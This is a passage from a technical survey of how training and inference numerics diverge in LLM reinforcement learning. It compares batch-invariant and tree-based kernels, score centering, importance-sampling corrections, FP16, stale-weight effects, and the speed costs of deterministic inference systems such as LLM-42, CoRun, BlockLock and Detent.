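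The VeXact paper offers a reason for each failure. A recomputed probability describes a policy that didn't generate the tokens. The engine's probability is correct, but the gradient still updates the trainer's version of the model, and an improvement there may not carry over to the engine. In the first ten steps of a GSM8K run, 17.3% of token log-probabilities moved in the wrong direction given their rewards, compared with none when using VeXact.

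### Different GPU layouts and model designs

Batch-invariant kernels alone can't make an engine that uses tensor parallelism produce the same numbers as a trainer such as FSDP, which computes each layer without splitting it across GPUs. Zhang and colleagues solved this with tree-based invariant kernels (TBIK), which add numbers in the same binary-tree order however the layer is split.

Suppose a sum has eight parts. An ordinary kernel on one GPU adds them from left to right. On two GPUs, each adds four parts and then they combine the totals, which is a different order. TBIK always adds neighbouring parts in pairs, then adds those totals in pairs, then adds the last two totals. These additions are the same on one, two or four GPUs. One GPU does all three rounds. With two, each does the first two rounds on its half, and only the last addition combines results from both. With four, each adds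 one pair before they combine their totals.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, with vLLM split over four GPUs and FSDP as the trainer. Batch-invariant kernels alone reduced the KL divergence, and TBIK brought it to zero. The share of problems solved on the first attempt reached 0.60 with ordinary kernels, 0.68 with batch-invariant kernels and 0.73 with TBIK. In a separate timing test on Qwen3-8B, the full set of kernels raised latency by 22–63%.

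Jiang's August 2026 post *IsoExec* extends the fixed tree to other ways of dividing a model, including spreading its experts over several GPUs. IsoExec is part of SkyRL, a reinforcement learning framework that uses vLLM and Megatron. IsoExec also guards against the accidental changes that worried vLLM's developers. A shared "execution contract" lists the kernel for each part of the model and every setting that can affect rounding. The two programs compare fingerprints of the contract and reject any GPU layout for which nobody has proved that the results match.

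Some newer models need more than a fixed order of addition. Gated DeltaNet, a layer that replaces attention in some Qwen models, keeps a running state instead of a growing cache. Engines update this state token by token during decode, but trainers process the text in chunks with a different algorithm, which rounds differently. Using the token-by-token method everywhere makes the results match, but it made the layer's training pass 4.4 times slower in Jiang's test. IsoExec first computes the state at the start of every chunk, then runs the token-by-token method in all the chunks at once. During decode, it resets the state to the same values at each chunk boundary. With IsoExec, the training pass is only 1.4 times slower than normal.

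On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, IsoExec raised the average time for a training step by 25%, from 1,225 to 1,534 seconds. Jiang saw no meaningful improvement in reward over 50 steps. This result is weak evidence against matching, because the standard run in the VeXact experiment began to fail only after step 280.

Miles, a training framework built on slime, has had a "true on-policy" mode since its first release in November 2025. According to LMSYS's *Introducing Miles*, the mode combines the Thinking Machines kernels with FlashAttention 3 and the matrix multiplication library DeepGEMM, and brings the KL divergence to exactly 0. Nine months later, LMSYS's *Miles v0.1* still listed only the Qwen 3 family as supported.

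### Corrections and higher precision

If cheaper methods also keep training stable, few teams will want to rebuild their trainers. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, call complete elimination of the mismatch impractical because of what it costs in rollout speed. They trace the instability to one part of the update, which they call drift. Let s be the gradient of the trainer's log-probability for a sampled token, and s̄ its average when the engine does the sampling. The average update is then

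E[R·s] = E[R]·s̄ + Cov(R, s).

The covariance is the useful term because it reflects which tokens led to higher rewards. The other term is the drift. Suppose every response earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. On-policy, s̄ is zero and the updates cancel out. If the engine picks some tokens slightly more often than the trainer would, the updates no longer cancel, and they move the trainer's probabilities towards the engine's. The engine then receives the trainer's new weights, and its rounding shifts the probabilities again. The engine's probabilities therefore move along with the trainer's, and a small error can build up over hundreds of steps.

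Score centering subtracts s̄ from each update. It needs only the engine's log-probabilities for the 128 most likely tokens at each position, and it added less than 1% to the running time. Marek and Ryabinin tested it on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with increasingly coarse number formats in the engine. With the coarsest format, score centering reached 30% training accuracy, compared with 12% for the next best method and under 5% for the rest. They deliberately made the mismatch severe so that short runs would show clear differences.

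Marek and Ryabinin's training was stable for 800 steps with an ordinary 8-bit engine and no correction. This seems to conflict with the VeXact experiment, where a model of the same size failed after 280 steps. Response length may explain the difference, since Marek and Ryabinin used short sequences and gaps add up over a response.

Importance weighting also removes drift, but a few tokens with huge ratios can dominate the update. Truncated importance sampling therefore caps the ratio, often at 2 or 3. *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fixed cap treats tokens unevenly. If the trainer's odds for a token are twice the engine's, the ratio is 1.5 when the trainer gives the token a probability of 50%, but only 1.01 at 99%. The cap therefore mainly affects tokens the model is unsure about. The paper's version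 tightens the cap as confidence rises, and had the best average score among the methods compared on three mixture-of-experts models.

The strongest evidence for corrections comes from the VeXact paper itself. In its GRPO tests, truncated importance sampling closely tracked the exact baseline when combined with sequence rejection, which discards any rollout whose total mismatch is too large. According to the paper, however, rejection can throw away useful rollouts, and teams without an exact baseline have to guess the thresholds. Fireworks AI's *frontier lab training infrastructure as a service* describes a run on a GLM model with a KL divergence of about 0.013, more than ten times the level in the BigMath run. The corrections discarded about 45% of the tokens, and the reward still collapsed around step 20. Fireworks sells matched training, so it had reason to choose a run where corrections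 failed.

In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduce the mismatch by switching from BF16 to FP16. Both formats use 16 bits, but FP16 uses three more for precision and three fewer for range. The next number after 1 is about 1.0078 in BF16 and 1.0010 in FP16. In their measurements, the switch made the mismatch over whole responses about 24 times smaller.

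They tested the switch from BF16 to FP16 on 1,460 maths problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve 20–80% of the time, so a sound method should reach nearly 100%. In BF16, GRPO with truncated importance sampling peaked at 82% in one training framework and 88% in another, then collapsed. Masking whole responses with large importance ratios was stable but slow, and peaked at 95%. In FP16, plain importance weighting reached 99% with no loss of speed. FP16 also helped on a 14-billion-parameter model and on Qwen3-30B-A3B.

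Qi and colleagues also argue that any correction helps improve the trainer's version of the model, but users get the engine's version, which may be slightly worse. FP16 shrinks this gap and exact matching closes it. However, the largest value FP16 can represent is only about 65,000, and Qi and colleagues concede that values in very large models might exceed it.

Two other remedies each remove one source of mismatch. Miles can record which experts the engine chose for each token and make the trainer use the same ones. For teams that want faster 8-bit rollouts, LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) reports that also training in 8 bits eliminates the inconsistency that quantization causes.

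### Stale weights

Matching kernels give matching probabilities only while the engine and trainer hold the same weights. In large jobs, the weights often differ. Some rollouts take minutes and others hours, so asynchronous systems let the engine keep generating while the trainer updates its weights. In Miles's showcase run, on the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.2, the engine's weights were on average 1.7 steps behind. Such training is off-policy even with identical kernels, and Marek and Ryabinin conclude that it needs a correction anyway.

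Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two effects. They run the trainer once more with the engine's older weights, which gives a third probability, p_old. The total gap then splits exactly:

log p − log q = (log p − log p_old) + (log p_old − log q).

The first bracket is the policy lag, caused by the trainer's own updates, and the second is the numerical discrepancy, caused by the engine's arithmetic. With an 8-bit engine, the discrepancy stayed near 0.02 per token throughout training. With a stale 16-bit engine, the discrepancy was below 0.001, while the lag grew a hundredfold. The error caused by the lag also goes into the next update and makes the next lag larger.

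Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B for 40 steps on Countdown, a number puzzle, with one problem or the other. The stale engine kept its initial weights throughout. On-policy training reached 46.5% test accuracy.

| Correction | 8-bit engine | Stale engine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Truncated importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

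Score centering fully corrected the numerical discrepancy but did badly with stale weights, where no correction came close to on-policy accuracy. Li and colleagues therefore propose using score centering for the numerical discrepancy and clipping for stale weights, and refreshing the engine's weights when the importance ratios spread too widely. Their runs were short and used small models, and their 40 steps of staleness is far more than Miles's 1.7.

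The VeXact paper defends exact matching with the same distinction between staleness and numerical mismatch. Clipping can control staleness but fails against numerical mismatch, so a team with both problems has to tune two corrections without knowing which one is at fault when a run collapses. Exact matching leaves only the staleness to correct. This is a good argument for using exact matching to diagnose failures and set thresholds. It is unclear whether an asynchronous run would also learn better with it, because the TorchTitan and IsoExec experiments were synchronous and the VeXact experiments did not test staleness.

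## What deterministic inference costs, and cheaper ways to get it

Published measurements of the deterministic modes range from 24% more time to more than ten times the usual latency. The low figures come from batch jobs on one GPU, and the highest from four-GPU servers under more load than the deterministic mode could handle.

### The measurements

Thinking Machines tested speed by running Qwen3-8B on one GPU and requesting 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. Standard vLLM took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel reduced that to 42. The company had put little work into speed and attributed much of the slowdown to vLLM's unoptimized FlexAttention integration.

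In September 2025, LMSYS reported that SGLang's deterministic mode was 34.35% slower on average in a test with 256 requests to Qwen3-8B. That average covers the FlashInfer and FlashAttention 3 backends but excludes Triton, which was 45–55% slower. CUDA graphs made deterministic inference about 2.8 times faster. LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility, and aimed to reduce the slowdown to below 20%.

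In January 2026, Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode lowered throughput by 24–36% on offline jobs of 4,096 requests. In a smaller test of mixed traffic, ten ordinary requests together produced 845 tokens per second, and eleven produced 931. When the eleventh needed deterministic output, throughput fell to 415 because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels.

Later tests used larger models and found larger slowdowns. The table converts each result to time relative to the same engine's standard mode. Xin and colleagues' figures, published in November 2026, are for latency per output token, and the others are for the time to finish a job.

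| Test | Engine | Model | GPUs | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | vLLM demonstration | Qwen3-8B | 1 | 1.6 |
| LMSYS | SGLang, September 2025 | Qwen3-8B | 1 H200 | 1.24–1.55 |
| Gond and colleagues | SGLang 0.5.3rc0 | Llama-3.1-8B | 1 H100 | 1.3–1.6 |
| Zhao and colleagues | vLLM 0.25.0 | Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3, Hy3 | several | up to 3.8 |
| Xin and colleagues | SGLang, 2026 development version | Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4 H100s | 1.59–6.34 |
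| Xin and colleagues | vLLM 0.26.0 | the same two | 4 H100s | 2.83–10.3 |

### Why the figures differ

A 36% fall in throughput means that the same job takes 56% longer, so the two early SGLang tests roughly agree. Latency can rise much more because requests queue. Suppose a standard server can finish ten requests per second and a deterministic one can finish six. If eight arrive per second, the standard server keeps up, but the deterministic one falls behind by two more requests every second. Each request then waits longer than the one before it, so the measured latency ratio depends on how long the test lasts.

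Xin and colleagues set their loads as fractions of the standard engine's maximum, so the deterministic modes sometimes received more than they could handle. They report that the largest gaps come from runs in which the queue kept growing. A single decode step involves no queue, and in SGLang's deterministic mode it took 1.36–2.00 times as long as normal on five multi-GPU set-ups. That range is a better guide to how much the mode slows a server with spare capacity.

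Both modes slow down the all-reduce that using several GPUs adds, but vLLM's mode is also slow on one GPU. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) timed fixed groups of four requests, again with no queue, and found that vLLM's mode took 2.2–2.5 times as long as standard vLLM on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B.

The slowdown also depends on the engine version. When Gond and colleagues sent Llama-3.1-8B 12 to 18 requests per second, SGLang's deterministic mode raised median latency from 2.15 to 4.64 seconds at the lowest rate and from 2.84 to 10.6 seconds at the highest. Xin and colleagues repeated the test on a newer SGLang, and median latency rose by only 39–49%. They used a different version of the H100, which may explain part of the improvement, but the deterministic mode also ran 1.76 times as fast on the newer SGLang as on the older one.

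vLLM's mode has also changed since the November test. Xin and colleagues used version 0.26.0, which still switched off the custom all-reduce that vLLM's November 2026 documentation keeps on. vLLM's release notes for version 0.27.0 also list a new batch-invariant RMSNorm. The range of 2.83–10.3 therefore describes an older engine, and the current cost on several GPUs is probably lower.

### Where the time goes

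Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the slowdown in vLLM. Zhao and colleagues measured one decode step for 32 requests, and batch-invariant mode lengthened it from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds. Four groups of matrix multiplications each added 8.6 to 19.2 milliseconds, attention added 14.0, and RMSNorm added 0.2.

Batch-invariant kernels are slower partly because they can't split sums or change their tile size. Suppose a GPU has 114 cores and a multiplication has 120 tiles. The GPU processes 114 tiles, then the last six while 108 cores sit idle. An ordinary kernel can use another tile size that divides the work more evenly.

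However, much of the loss comes from unoptimized kernels, which batch invariance doesn't require. Gond and colleagues report that the Thinking Machines kernel peaked at 194 trillion operations per second on one matrix shape from Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 527 trillion for cuBLAS. Thinking Machines reported a loss of about 20% for its own kernel. The kernel does not use the H100's dedicated hardware for moving data. DeepGEMM, DeepSeek's open-source matrix library, is also batch-invariant and much faster. When Xin and colleagues substituted it for cuBLAS, the average time for matrix multiplication changed by only 1–2%. SGLang's mode uses DeepGEMM, while vLLM's used Triton kernels in version 0.26.0. This may explain much of the difference between the two engines.

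Attention without splits is slow when requests differ in length, because one core may still be processing a long cache after the others have finished. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, turning off splits during decode reduced throughput by 15–41% with prompts of varied length, but by only 1–9% with prompts of similar length.

The deterministic modes also lose some fused kernels. Standard SGLang computes RMSNorm in one kernel, but the deterministic mode that Gond and colleagues tested ran the RMSNorm steps separately in Python, which took up to seven times as long. When a model runs across several GPUs, a standard engine uses the fastest all-reduce for the amount of data, while the tested modes always used the same tree-based all-reduce.

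### Who should pay

Gond and colleagues object that batch-invariant kernels add a fixed overhead to every request. Evaluations, safety audits and regression tests need bitwise-identical outputs, but most traffic does not. Since all requests in a batch go through the same kernels, a single request that needs determinism slows down the rest. An operator could batch the two kinds of request separately, but the batches would be smaller and less efficient. Engine developers also have to maintain a second set of kernels.

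Their point that creative uses benefit from randomness is weaker, because a deterministic server still gives varied answers if the user changes the seed.

The objection applies mainly to public services with mixed traffic, because in reinforcement learning or a benchmark run, every request may need the guarantee. Developers have therefore looked for ways to apply the guarantee to only some requests and for ways to reduce its overhead for all of them.

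### Decoding fast and checking afterwards

LLM-42, the system that Gond and colleagues built on SGLang, lets each request say whether it needs deterministic output. Ordinary requests run as usual. For the others, LLM-42 generates tokens with the fast kernels and then checks them in a second pass that always has the same shape. Suppose it checks four tokens at a time and has already confirmed "Feynman":

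1. The fast kernels continue with "was born in", sharing a batch with any other requests.
2. The verifier runs "Feynman was born in" through the model in one pass and computes its own choice after each word. It gets "was", "born" and "on".
3. The first two choices match. The engine keeps "was born", adds the verifier's "on", and discards "in".
4. The engine replaces the cached keys and values with the verifier's, then resumes fast decoding.

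If all the words had matched, the engine would also have kept the verifier's token after "in". Every check therefore yields at least one new token, and the user sees only confirmed tokens. The result is reproducible because most standard kernels are position-invariant, so a pass of fixed shape always rounds the same way. LLM-42 turns off attention splits in the verifier and avoids mixing prompts arbitrarily during prefill.

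Checking a few tokens at a time uses the GPU inefficiently and takes up to 0.75 milliseconds per token, compared with 0.05 for a window of 512 tokens. But a mismatch in a long window wastes more work. The engine had to regenerate about 7% of tokens with a window of 32 and 46% with a window of 256. LLM-42 therefore checks short windows from several requests together, such as eight windows of 32 tokens.

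When one in eleven requests required deterministic output, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, more than twice as many as SGLang's deterministic mode. It was still faster on seven of eight offline workloads when every request required determinism.

Later tests by Zhao and colleagues were less favourable to LLM-42, which was slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode when all requests needed determinism. With 256 requests running and a 64-token window, an average of four requests become ready for checking at every step. LLM-42 also discarded 18% of its fast tokens on Qwen3-8B and 45% on Qwen3-30B-A3B, probably because rounding can change the choice of experts. It therefore suits services in which few requests need determinism.

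### Fixing the shape of the batch

CoRun, a system by Zhao and colleagues, also relies on position invariance but needs no second pass. It processes each prompt alone, so no other request can affect the prefill. During decode, it always runs a batch of 256 slots and pads the empty ones, so standard kernels run on the same shape at every step. It still has to turn off attention splits during decode and use a fixed all-reduce. It also attaches the random-number state to the request, so a sampled answer doesn't change if the request moves to another slot.

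The decode step that took 88.4 milliseconds in vLLM's batch-invariant mode took 32.6 with CoRun. Across three large models, CoRun's throughput was 15–324% higher than that mode's. In one DeepSeek-V3 test, CoRun also outperformed standard vLLM, which had mixed prefill with decode and so could not use a CUDA graph for attention. The paper tested determinism on only 32 prompts, with up to eight output tokens each, but it also gives a proof that the method works if the kernels have the stated properties.

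With a single active request, CoRun became slower than vLLM's mode once the padding exceeded 64 slots. CoRun also processes prompts one at a time, so long prompts delay the requests behind them.

BlockLock still prefills requests together. Its main version rounds the prompt length up to a multiple of 64 tokens, groups requests of similar length, and pads them all to the same width. If a group has four requests and a width of 192 tokens, the kernels always process four rows of 192, whatever the other three prompts contain. All four requests then decode together. A second version packs the prompts into one long row with the protected request at the end, fills any gap with dummy tokens, and decodes only that request.

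BlockLock's main version added 5.4–6.9% to standard vLLM's latency on groups of four. It was more than three times as fast as an imitation of CoRun, but that test padded four requests to CoRun's 256 slots, a load for which CoRun was not designed. With 4,096-token rows, the imitation was slightly faster. BlockLock guarantees matching output only if the number of requests in a group stays the same. Qi and colleagues tested neither mixture-of-experts models nor a server with a changing queue. The small overhead is therefore promising for organised batch jobs, but the tests don't show how much BlockLock would slow a busy public server.

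### Faster batch-invariant kernels

DeepSeek kept full batch invariance and wrote better kernels. *DeepSeek-V4* describes two kernels for attention during decode. The first gives each sequence to one core, which is efficient while every core has work. The second handles the final round, when too few sequences remain to fill every core, by splitting each sequence across several cores. With 114 cores and 120 sequences, for example, the first kernel would process 114 sequences and the second would divide the last six among many cores. The second kernel adds the numbers in the same order as the first, so a sequence gets the same bits from either one.

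DeepSeek also replaced cuBLAS with DeepGEMM and dropped split-K in most places. It reports that the attention overhead is negligible and that matrix multiplication matches or beats ordinary split-K in most major cases, but it gives no timings for either. Gond and colleagues had warned that fast batch-invariant kernels would need extensive work for each model and GPU. DeepSeek could justify that work for its own flagship model. General engines such as vLLM and SGLang have to support many models, though they can reuse DeepGEMM.

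### Fixing the choice of kernel

Xin and colleagues observe that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant once the engine has chosen them, but the choice itself depends on the batch. For the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, the engine keeps a table of settings for different batch sizes and uses the row nearest to the current size. Their system, Detent, always uses the same row.

Detent finds such choices systematically. Developers rewrite the engine's selection code in a small language and mark the inputs that depend on the batch. A solver traces how those inputs reach the final choice and finds the fewest values the engine must hold constant to stop them from affecting it. Llama-3.1-70B needed six such values and Qwen3-30B-A3B needed nine. The engine keeps these values constant while it serves requests.

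A tuner picks the fastest permitted values for a sample of the expected traffic, usually in 10–20 minutes. It treats the running time as a sum,

T = C + T(attention) + T(experts) + T(all-reduce) + T(matrix multiplication),

where C is all other work. If each term depends only on its own settings, the tuner can minimise them one at a time. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, this left 3,020 settings to search instead of 1.6 million combinations, and the tuner had to time only 76. The terms interacted slightly, by at most about 1%, so the result was within 2.1% of the best combination.

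Detent also uses DeepGEMM and an all-reduce that adds in a fixed order. It runs a version of FlashAttention 3 with fixed-size splits, as Thinking Machines had proposed. Averaged over the loads in each workload, its latency was 1.04–1.17 times the standard engine's. It passed the same batch-invariance tests as the two deterministic modes, and its GSM8K accuracy did not differ significantly from SGLang's.

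Xin and colleagues compared Detent with LLM-42 by running Llama-3.1-8B on one H100. Detent made every request deterministic and raised median latency by 3.5–5.1% over standard SGLang. LLM-42's latency was 15–20% higher than Detent's when only 2% of requests needed determinism, and about four to five times as high when all did. On offline jobs with long documents, LLM-42 was up to 2.6% faster when at most 20% of requests needed determinism.

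Detent had to port LLM-42 to its newer version of SGLang for this comparison. The port failed the offline accuracy check set in advance, and Detent changed the check after seeing the data. The reason for the change is sound, because the original check compared LLM-42 with each SGLang version's deterministic mode, which had become much faster between versions. In a direct comparison, the port's throughput was within 2% of the original's. If others can reproduce Detent's overhead results, there is much less to gain from making only some requests deterministic.

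### Training with Detent

A trainer that uses Detent's kernels and fixed values can match the engine's probabilities exactly. Xin and colleagues tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO in BF16, on the maths problems previously used to compare BF16 with FP16. With the standard engine, the reward fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500, and accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 29.2% to 8.5%. With Detent, the KL divergence stayed at zero through step 600 and the reward reached 0.843.

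The Detent run took 1.18 times as long per token, compared with a 2.4-fold slowdown in the TorchTitan experiment, though the models and set-ups differ. It was only one run on a small model, and switching to FP16 had also stabilised training on these problems without slowing it down. Xin and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K for 100 steps. Detent's trainer matched the engine bit for bit on every token, and the time per token stayed within 4% of the standard set-up's. For Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, they tested only the rollouts. With seeded sampling, throughput was 13–16% lower than the standard engine's but 27–35% higher than SGLang's deterministic mode's.

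Detent's speed depends on traffic that resembles the tuning sample. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a stream of long documents took 4.17 times as long with settings tuned for short chats as with the right settings, and the median wait for the first token rose from 238 milliseconds to 4.75 seconds. Retuning restores the speed but can change the outputs, so anyone who wants to reproduce an old answer has to keep the old settings.

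The guarantee also covers only one deployment at a time. Extending it across different numbers of GPUs would require something like the fixed-tree kernels of Zhang and colleagues as well. Detent controls only which kernel is used, so developers must write the selection programs and supply kernels that really are batch-invariant.
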